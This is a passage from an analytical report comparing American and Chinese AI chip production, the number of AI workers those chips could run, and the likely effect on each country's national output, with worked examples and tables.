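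| Total | | 1.5 million |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should produce 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That is about 26 times Huawei's total, because Nvidia would make about four times as many chips and each would do six to seven times as much arithmetic.

For later years, Epoch AI counts only Chinese HBM, leaving out the stockpile and smuggling. It uses estimates from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that CXMT will go from starting 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75 per cent of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. On these assumptions, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of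 Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

Huawei's projected output is nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028, but the two figures are not comparable because the first includes chips made with foreign HBM and the second does not. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 per cent in 2028.

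The reasons for the gap also change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 it has only 11 times as much HBM but gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. More Chinese memory will therefore help less than it seems, unless China's chips improve too.

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has half the rated performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. Huawei has since brought its plans forward and now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by designing the chips for less precise arithmetic. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) take the new schedule into account and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in both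 chip performance and total output until 2030.

Huawei plans to spend the following decade stacking logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes that by 2031, two or more layers made with its existing process will together hold as many transistors per square millimetre as one layer of a far more advanced chip. The first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser logic dies in 2028.

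Huawei is practising stacking on phone chips, which are easier because they are small and run cool. It reports that folding raised transistor density by 54 per cent in its 2026 phone chip. But a teardown found that the chip's lower die was mostly cache (small, fast memory) and input-output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). Huawei has therefore stacked rather little logic so far.

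Large AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips, because larger dies are more likely to have defects and one bad die ruins the pair. Using the same defect rate as before, Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-die stacks would work at phone size, but only about 1 per cent at 800 square millimetres. China can buy the tools for bonding two layers, but export controls cover some of the tools it would need for three or more.

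Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. If Chinese firms start 2 million memory wafers a month, a figure Epoch AI calls optimistic, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Even then, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Three of the forecast's choices matter for the size of the AI workforce:

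- It assumes that memory is the limit. If SMIC cannot make enough logic dies, Huawei's output will be lower.
- It leaves slower memory out of the later years, although half of Huawei's 2026 chips use it. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add nearly 400,000 H100e to the 2028 total of 1 million.
- It measures arithmetic. In memory bandwidth, Nvidia's lead in 2028 is 32 to 1 instead of about 100 to 1.

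Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would still make only 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion.

### Why the Voltcraft forecast looks different

*Voltcraft*, an August 2026 report by the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk for the American Enterprise Institute, seems to forecast that the lead will narrow much faster. Fedasiuk told the newsletter Faster, Please! that the United States makes about 20 times as much compute as China. He said that by 2028 the United States could make eight times as many "chipsets" as China, and China could meet a third of its own demand for compute.

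The two forecasts give similar estimates of the current compute lead, 20 to 1 and 26 to 1. Fedasiuk compares all American producers with all Chinese ones, while Epoch AI compares two companies, but this makes little difference because Huawei produces about 80 per cent of China's AI compute.

The forecasts for 2028 differ mostly because they use different units. Fedasiuk measures the present lead in compute but the 2028 lead in number of chips. He said the answer depends on whether one counts chips, the electricity they use or their performance. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip in 2028 to be about 9.5 times as powerful as Huawei's. Dividing Epoch's figure of 100 to 1 for the compute lead by 9.5 gives a lead of about 10 to 1 in number of chips, close to Fedasiuk's figure of 8 to 1.

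If the eightfold lead is read as a lead in compute, China would have to make about 12 million H100e in 2028. That is far less likely, because it is more than Huawei could make even with the extreme amount of smuggled memory that Epoch AI considers.

Counting chips also reverses the trend. Nvidia's lead over Huawei by number of chips is only 4 to 1 in 2026, so a lead of 8 or 10 to 1 in 2028 would be wider. The lead widens because Huawei runs out of foreign memory. A forecast that changes units between the two years can make a growing lead look like a shrinking one, and the simplest way to catch this is to compare both years in H100 equivalents.

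In a third estimate, which Feith cited in testimony in June 2026, the Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026 and Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. That is a lead of between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1, which falls between Epoch AI's 2026 ratios with and without foreign memory. The public estimates of the current American lead in compute production vary considerably, but none is below about 20 to 1.

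Fedasiuk's longer-term forecast is less favourable to the United States. He expects China to produce advanced chips in volume within five or six years, and thinks that within 10 to 20 years it could flood the world market with subsidised chips, as it did with solar cells.

### Whether export controls help Huawei

Critics argue that export controls speed up China's switch to domestic technology. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research and customers it might not otherwise win. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a study that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports that AI demand has also raised profits at Chinese chip companies 18.5-fold.

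The argument is most convincing for software. Nvidia improved CUDA over many years by fixing the problems that demanding customers found. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could now help improve CANN in the same way, because they are short of compute and so have good reason to get the most out of every Ascend chip. They would have much less reason to do so if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

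But a guaranteed market does not produce more chips when the factories are already selling everything they can make. Shortages of memory and of machines for making advanced chips limit their output. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes Beijing's draft plan for a network of data centres using 80 per cent domestic chips by 2028, and doubts that Chinese factories can make enough of them.

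Beijing also began its push for self-sufficiency before the controls. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before Washington restricted AI chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the industry, told TIME that Beijing has its own reasons to look as if it is blocking American chips, including to make Chinese companies buy domestic ones. Huawei would therefore have had some protected market even if Washington had never restricted Nvidia's sales.

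Controls on chips reduce China's compute now and raise demand for Huawei's products, while controls on the machines and memory used to make chips limit how much of that demand Huawei can meet. Lifting only the chip controls would give China more compute immediately and take some customers from Huawei, but it would do nothing about the memory shortage. Lifting the controls on machines would do far more to increase China's chip production.

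Chinese firms invest in areas that the controls don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding dies together, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Most bonding machines are not subject to export controls. The controls may be backfiring, or Chinese firms may be using slower methods because Washington blocked the faster ones. On the evidence to 2026, the controls have denied China more compute than they have helped it to make. That could change in the 2030s if the techniques that Chinese firms developed under pressure work at scale.

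How long the lead lasts depends largely on what the US government does next. AI Futures Project argues that strict enforcement of export controls, extended to equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers a middle course more likely than either robust enforcement or giving up controls in exchange for concessions. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect further legislation after November's rule on overseas data centres.

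### What the American lead depends on

CSIS describes export controls as half of a strategy and building more compute in the United States and allied countries as the other half. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the 2026 spending of the largest American technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP. According to Hart, China plans to spend $532 billion over five years, which is about a sixth as much per year.

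Such spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace. Two more doublings would bring it to about 8 per cent of GDP at the economy's present size. Private investors supply most of the money and expect profits, so disappointing revenue could slow construction well before that point. Chinese state funding depends less on investors' moods, though the state also has other uses for the money.

For now, American companies are short of chips rather than data centers to put them in. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint, because new factories take years to build. So electricity has not yet determined the size of the lead, but it could as chip output rises.

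China is widening its lead in electricity. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than 15 times the American increase, so the United States added less than 29. The same source cites a RAND estimate that AI could need 117 gigawatts worldwide by 2028. If the United States hosted 72 per cent of that, its present share of compute, it would need 84 gigawatts, or about three years of additions at its 2024 rate. Meeting that demand would be difficult but possible, because companies can build their own gas turbines and use spare capacity on the grid.

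Data-centre electricity use is a poor measure of who has more AI compute, because it includes ordinary data centres and because less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts this use at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States and 140 in China in 2024, a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

In an August 2026 poll by the news site Heatmap, 75 per cent of respondents opposed local data centre development. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that lists the poll, also cites reports of moratoria and of voters trying to remove officials over the issue. It expects the opposition to raise costs and cause delays but not to stop construction. Fedasiuk suggests building more American-run data centres in the Gulf, Japan and Southeast Asia. That would keep the compute under American companies' control but within reach of foreign governments.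 It would also lower any ratio that counts only chips inside the United States.

The United States also depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading American AI chips. China claims Taiwan and could blockade it. If shipments stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but the American stock of AI chips would almost stop growing. TSMC's factory in Arizona would help a little. China would lose less because it is already largely cut off from TSMC's advanced chips, although it would probably also lose access to foreign chipmaking equipment.

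*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the Group of Seven and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. Rare earths are probably the most important of these materials for the chip industry, because they go into the magnets, lasers and polishing compounds that chip factories use. China restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States. Chipmakers use fairly small quantities and could stockpile them, so a cut-off would do more harm if it lasted for years or came unexpectedly. Replacing Chinese refining would also be slow.

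Finished components are a less familiar weak point. Data centres use optical modules to turn electrical signals into light and back. Chinese firms hold more than 60 per cent of the world market, according to *From optical modules to chips* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Other suppliers would need time to expand. A cut-off would lose China's suppliers a large export business, so Beijing is more likely to impose one in a serious crisis than in peacetime.

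### Worked example: the lead in 2030 and 2035

Published models of chip production stop around 2030, so judging the rivalry over decades requires assumptions that no detailed model supports. The three paths below start from each country's chip stock at the end of 2025 (14.4 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China) and add new chips each year.

Nvidia's output serves as a proxy for the chips installed in the United States, assuming that chips from Google and other American designers roughly offset the Nvidia chips that go abroad. The figure for 2027 lies between Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028. Chinese additions include chips from all domestic designers and some imports.

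| Chips added (million H100e) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low lead: United States | 23 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Low lead: China | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Middle lead: United States | 23 | 48 | 98 | 122 | 153 |
| Middle lead: China | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| High lead: United States | 23 | 48 | 98 | 147 | 220 |
| High lead: China | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

On the low path, shortages of electricity and money hold American additions at their 2027 level. Huawei reaches 18 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, and other Chinese designers add 10 million.

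The middle path assumes that China produces 1.4 million memory wafers a month instead of 2 million, a lower estimate that Epoch AI also cites. Scaling the 2030 calculation down accordingly gives Huawei 8 to 13 million H100e, and other designers bring the total to about 15 million. The path also assumes that American additions grow by 25 per cent a year after 2028.

On the high path, the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment much more tightly, and American compute additions grow by 50 per cent a year after 2028.

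In all three paths, American additions are assumed to grow by 25 per cent a year after 2030 and Chinese additions by 50 per cent. Chinese growth should be faster because China starts from a lower level and should by then have more memory and perhaps its own EUV machines.

| Path | US stock, 2030 | China stock, 2030 | Ratio, 2030 | US stock, 2035 | China stock, 2035 | Ratio, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
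| Low | 230 | 57 | 4 | 720 | 610 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 460 | 31 | 15 | 2,030 | 330 | 6 |
| High | 550 | 12 | 44 | 2,810 | 92 | 31 |

Stocks are in millions of H100 equivalents (H100e). On the middle path, the American lead widens from 7 to 1 in 2025 to about 22 to 1 in 2028, then narrows. The early widening is fairly likely, because American production is already more than 20 times Chinese production and China is running out of stockpiled memory. Large legal sales of Nvidia chips to China could prevent this widening.

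The 2035 ratios are much less certain. The middle ratio would be 11 if Chinese additions grew by 25 per cent a year after 2030, but less than 4 if they grew by 75 per cent. Leaving out chips more than five years old would lower the middle ratio only from 6 to 5, because newer chips provide most of the compute.

China's official target suggests that the middle path overestimates China's chip stock. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). If the ministry measures this in 16-bit arithmetic, as is common, the target equals about 10 million H100e, a third of the Chinese stock on the middle path. However, the target probably leaves out smuggled chips, and China may exceed it.

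Forecasts of self-sufficiency are harder to use because they predict what share of its own demand a country can meet. A country that buys few chips can meet all of its demand and still be far behind. Li reports a projection that China will be 66 per cent self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035, which is consistent with any of the three paths.

Electricity is the main reason to take the low path seriously. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. Even if 2028 chips need only a fifth as much power for the same compute, the 98 million H100e that the middle path adds that year would require about 27 gigawatts, roughly equal to the net increase in American generating capacity in 2024.

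A halt in Taiwanese chip production would affect the forecast more than any of these assumptions. If the United States stopped receiving new chips at the end of 2028 while China stayed on the middle path, the US lead would fall from 22:1 to 6:1 within two years, and China would overtake the United States in 2034.

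## Estimating how many AI workers the chips can run

The forecasts of the compute lead give a ratio between two stocks of chips. Comparing those stocks with a labour force requires converting them into AI workers, where one AI worker is one continuously running copy of a model.

### Heim's argument

Lennart Heim said in a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, that a company with ten times its competitor's compute essentially has ten times as many AI agents working for it. He later made this "virtual employees" argument for RAND in 2025.

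RAND compares a country with few chips to a manufacturer with few production lines. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over more units and can afford to experiment with new products. In AI, the main fixed cost is developing the model. A company that can serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million spreads that cost over fewer people. It also collects less data and earns less revenue, so it can buy fewer chips for the next model.

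Heim expected newer models to make chips scarcer. Reasoning models write out long workings before answering, so a reply that once took a second of chip time may take ten, during which nobody else can use that capacity. Companies have since made the argument in policy papers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, describes a 2028 scenario in which the United States has kept its compute advantage through tighter controls and faster adoption.

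Heim's proportion holds if the two countries have equally efficient models and chips and use the same share of their chips for inference. Even then, it gives only the ratio of their AI workers, and a tenfold lead of 1 million to 100,000 would mean little next to China's labour force.

### The formula and its terms

The number of AI workers is the computing power available for running models, divided by the computing power that one worker needs:

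workers = (chips × operations per second × utilisation × share used for inference) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. Models read and write tokens one at a time or in batches.

**Operations per second.** An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Many companies now run their models in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit figure is a conservative estimate.

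**Utilisation** is the share of the rated operations that the chips actually perform. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts it at 5 to 30 per cent for inference. It is low because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token, which leaves its arithmetic circuits idle. Operators reduce this idle time by serving hundreds of users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. This is harder with agents because the chip also has to store what each agent has read and written so far, so fewer agents fit in memory when tasks are long. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how this limit can leave both the arithmetic circuits and the memory connections underused.

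**Share used for inference.** OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). From press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at about $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training, so inference made up 40 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how companies also use AI chips for other things, such as choosing the posts that people see on social media, so the share for a whole country is probably lower. A national figure of one half therefore describes what a country could devote to AI workers if it wanted to.

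**Operations per token.** For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. OpenAI does not publish how many its models use, but Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion.

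**Tokens per second per worker** is the hardest term to estimate because it requires a judgement about how many tokens equal a person's work. Epoch AI estimates this in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. The second is based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take a person an hour. It used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 for each second of the person's time. Commercial models typically serve each user at 30 to 60 tokens a second.

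### Worked example: AI workers at the end of 2025

As an illustration, suppose utilisation is 10 per cent, the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and each worker produces 50 tokens a second.

- One H100e performs 10¹⁵ × 10% = 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
- One worker needs 2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second.
- One H100e therefore runs 10 workers, and 1 million H100e run 10 million.

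The world stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, with 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If each country used half its chips for inference, the United States could run about 72 million AI workers and China about 10 million.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Term | Illustration | Plausible range | American AI workers |
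|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per H100e | 10¹⁵ | 1–2 × 10¹⁵ | 72–144 million |
| Utilisation | 10% | 5–30% | 36–216 million |
| Share used for inference | 50% | 40–60% | 58–86 million |
| Parameters used per token | 100 billion | 50–300 billion | 24–144 million |
| Tokens per second per worker | 50 | 8–280 | 13–450 million |

If the change in each row applies to both countries, both figures move by the same factor and the ratio stays at about 7 to 1. Heim's argument about relative numbers is therefore much safer than any estimate of absolute numbers.

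### Checking the illustration against other estimates

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to 300 million. It started from 480,000 H100e used for inference and about 19 trillion tokens a day, which is 460 tokens a second for each H100e, close to the 500 in the illustration. The token figure is based partly on how many messages ChatGPT users send. Older studies divided compute by the processing power of a human brain, which would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. That method depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's processing power and does not account for how AI models work.

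01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates only 6.8 million workers for the whole world. It assumes 6 million H200-class chips, less than a third of Epoch AI's total, and 100 tokens a second per worker. It also reserves chip capacity for each worker around the clock, although it defines the job as 40 hours a week. If workers shared that capacity in shifts, the total would be about four times as high.

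In June 2026, it became possible to measure directly how many AI agents a chip can run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of real coding agents, in sessions of up to 200 steps, and adds agents until the system can no longer keep up a set speed. Nvidia reports that at 30 tokens a second, its GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip and its H200 ran 1.4. The average chip in the GB300's generation, Blackwell, counts as about 2.4 H100 equivalents (H100e).

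Context length, the amount of text an agent has to keep in memory, makes a similar difference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The total is 20 billion tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, as in ordinary chat. It falls to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million at 128,000, a fortieth of the chat figure.

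Converted to the same unit, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Tokens per second per worker | AI workers per H100e used for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 50 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | about 31 | 15 |
| 01.me, world in early 2026 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Artificial Analysis test, GB300 | 30 | 24 |
| Artificial Analysis test, H200 | 30 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, Blackwell chips, 25,000-token inputs | 50 | 15 |
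| Epoch AI, Blackwell chips, 128,000-token inputs | 50 | 1.3 |

Ten workers per H100e is a reasonable middle estimate for new chips on tasks of moderate length. It is too high for older chips, very long tasks, or models much larger than Kimi K2.6.

The test results also suggest that the American lead in AI workers is wider than 7 to 1, because China has few Blackwell chips. If Chinese chips ran only as many agents per H100e as the H200, China's million H100e for inference would run 1.4 million workers instead of 10 million. The true difference is probably smaller, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, and Chinese engineers have a strong incentive to tune their chips. China's many H20s also have better memory than their rating implies.

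The formula assumes that the chips can run more workers if each one is slower, and the GB300's results closely match this. Forkast reports that the GB300 runs 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, and about 61,400 at 30. Total output is about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt at both speeds.

### When the two workforces would be equal

The American labour force is about 170 million people and the Chinese about 770 million. If *S* is the world stock in millions of H100e and the national shares stay the same, the combined human and AI workforces are equal when:

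170 + 3.6*S* = 770 + 0.5*S*

Here 3.6 is 10 workers × 50% × 72%, and 0.5 is 10 × 50% × 10%. The two countries' workforces would be equal at about 194 million H100e, nearly ten times the stock at the end of 2025. Each country would then have about 867 million workers, including 697 million AI workers in the United States and 97 million in China. Counting only employed people would lower the threshold to about 180 million H100e.

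Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so companies added about 13 million H100e that year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach 194 million around May 2028. New chips take three to six months to enter service, so that many would be working in the second half of 2028. If the whole stock instead grew 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's older figure, it would reach 194 million in late 2027. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If additions stopped growing after 2026, the stock would not reach 194 million until early 2031.

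The national shares will not stay constant either. The difference between the two countries' stocks must reach 120 million H100e, which happens in mid-2028 on the middle path of the chip forecast. On the low path it happens at the start of 2029, but China's stock then grows so fast that the combined Chinese workforce is larger again by the end of 2035, if the human labour forces stay the same size.

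A tenfold error in any one term moves these dates a long way:

| AI workers per H100e | American AI workers, end of 2025 | Chinese AI workers, end of 2025 | World stock needed (H100e) | Date on the middle path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 million | 1 million | 1.9 billion | mid-2034 |
| 10 | 72 million | 10 million | 194 million | mid-2028 |
| 100 | 720 million | 100 million | 19 million | end of 2025 |

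In the bottom row, the United States is already level with China at the end of 2025, but economic statistics don't support this. That is a reason to doubt that each copy was worth a whole employee at that time, however many copies the chips could run. The top row is quite realistic for agents with very long contexts. On the low path, the United States would never catch up if each H100e ran only one worker.

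### What one AI worker can do

An AI worker runs for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee works. It may still do less useful work because it makes mistakes, lacks some skills or spends time waiting for instructions.

By March 2026 the best coding agents could work for hours without help, up from a few minutes not long before, according to 01.me. The post's estimate that an agent is worth 10 to 100 people on code and documents is a guess, with no measurement cited. The post has better evidence on ordinary office software. On OSWorld, which tests the ability to operate a computer through its screen, the best agent completed 72.7 per cent of tasks and people completed 72.4 per cent. However, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and later steps could take three times as long as earlier ones. If each step took as long as a person's, such an agent would do 37 to 71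 per cent of a person's work per hour.

If an agent completes 73 per cent of its tasks, someone still has to check its work to find the 27 per cent it failed. If checking takes a person half as long as doing the job, a company saves at most half of the labour, however many agents it runs. Software needs less human checking than most work because programs can test much of the output automatically.

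Milkweed's *Compute as People* converts chips directly into hours of work, without counting copies. It estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already complete. One chip running all week would then do the work of about eight full-time experts, which is close to the illustration's ten copies per chip. The estimate doesn't apply to the whole economy, because it leaves out every task that the models fail.

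These figures all go out of date quickly because AI is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and the rest from better models. The same chips could run many times more workers if users were content with last year's quality, but users tend to move to better models, which use up much of the saving. The 01.me post projects 72 billion AI workers by 2035, about 10,000 times its figure for 2026. The number of chips in that projection grows only 60-fold, so most of the increase depends on a guess about how much more efficient models and chips will become.

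### Who uses the capacity

The formula gives the number of AI workers the chips could run. The number actually working also depends on demand, which in 2026 exceeded what the chips could supply. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million tokens from a leading model. An AI worker running at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day, so the average Meta employee was using about a quarter of an AI worker, and these Apple engineers could each use slightly more than one.

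Epoch AI calculates that software engineers who use AI daily would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it at these rates. That is equivalent to 4 to 80 million AI workers, compared with the illustration's figure of about 100 million for the whole world. Demand also seems to be growing faster than the capacity to meet it, at about tenfold a year compared with 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

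Such growth could still stop if demand fell, because chips would sit idle and companies would be discouraged from ordering more. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that its payments for compute are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). China may have had weak demand before the United States. In the ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller noted reports that renting AI chips cost less in China than in America, which is odd if China is short of them and may mean that Chinese firms had found fewer uses for them.

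Chips in the United States also serve users abroad. OpenAI alone has around a billion users worldwide, and no American company publishes the share of its inference that serves foreign customers. If that share were 40 per cent, only 43 million of the illustration's 72 million AI workers would be working for Americans. The rest would still earn export revenue, and the US government could redirect them in an emergency, but until then they would not relieve a shortage of American labour. They therefore belong in an estimate of national income but not in an estimate of the workforce available to American employers.

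## Estimating what AI workers add to national output

On the middle path of the chip forecast, the United States would have enough chips in 2030 to run about 2.3 billion AI workers, and China about 155 million. These numbers do not translate directly into GDP, because AI workers do only mental work. Building a bridge takes steel, cranes, electricity and people on the site as well as a design, so past a certain point, adding designers does not produce more bridges.

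### A production function with two inputs

Economists describe this limit with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. The standard choice here is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For mental input *M* and physical input *P*, with equal weights, output is:

*Y* = (½ *M*^ρ + ½ *P*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to the square root of *M* × *P*, and adding more of either input raises output without limit. Below 1, output stays finite no matter how much of one input is added. At zero, output equals the scarcer input.

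Suppose country A has 10 units of mental input and 1 of physical input, while country B has 2 of each. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so A produces 1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1) = 1.8. B produces 2.0 at any elasticity because its inputs are equal.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output of A | Output of B | A's output with infinite mental input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.0 | infinite |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | infinite |
| 0.56 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
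| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

When the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical input is below about 0.56, A produces less than B. At 0.5 or below, A cannot overtake B however many chips it buys. Adding factories raises A's output much more. At 0.5, ten more units of mental input raise it from 1.8 to 1.9, while one more unit of physical input raises it to 3.3. A compute-rich country facing a factory-rich one therefore gains most from AI if it can use it to expand its own industry.

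Trade helps A, but it helps B more. If the two countries traded freely at σ = 0.5, their combined output would rise from 3.8 to 4.8. In a competitive market, a unit of physical input would be worth 16 units of mental input, so A would earn 2.1 and B 2.7. B would collect nearly three-quarters of the gain because it owns most of the physical input, which is the scarce one.

The result also depends on the weights. If mental input has a weight of one third instead of one half, A needs a much higher elasticity to stay ahead, above roughly 0.88.

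### What is known about the elasticity

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity between mental and physical work directly. The closest evidence is on capital and labour. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks and treat the capital–labour figures as an upper limit on it, because those figures also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines.

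Spending on computers supports a value below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

This evidence doesn't settle the value for AI, because it concerns substitution between machines and people rather than between thinking and doing. AI that controls robots would do some of both. Firms also find more ways to replace a scarce input over twenty years than over two. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable for the next decade or so, but it includes the value at which the order reverses.

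### Worked example: the United States and China in 2030

Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones that improve slowly, which they call "weak links", hold back total output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

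Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so at σ = 0.3 infinitely productive programming would raise output by about 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put all mental work at about a third of GDP. By their figures, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18 per cent (19 per cent without rounding). Even making 95 per cent of tasks infinitely productive would raise output only 3.6-fold.

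The same method gives a rough answer for the two countries. Suppose that half of the American labour force of 170 million does mental work, and a third of the Chinese labour force of 770 million. Suppose too that every AI worker equals one of these people and serves its own country. The AI workers of 2030 would then multiply American mental labour by 28 and Chinese mental labour by 1.6. With mental work at a third of GDP in both countries, output changes as follows:

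| Elasticity (σ) | American output | Chinese output | American gain relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +19% | +11% | 7% |
| 0.5 | +47% | +14% | 29% |
| 0.75 | +114% | +16% | 84% |
| 1 | +204% | +17% | 160% |

The United States needs a relative gain of 34 per cent to match China's total output in the mid-2020s, and 61 per cent in the central case for 2050. With these inputs, it gains 34 per cent at an elasticity of about 0.53 and 61 per cent at about 0.66. Both elasticities are towards the upper end of the plausible range.

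If each copy did only a tenth of a person's work, the relative gain at 0.3 would be 16 per cent instead of 7, because the United States would still have enough mental labour to get most of the available benefit while China would get almost none. A fifteenfold lead in AI workers therefore matters most while China is still short of them. The American advantage shrinks as AI improves, because China then needs fewer chips to get the full benefit.

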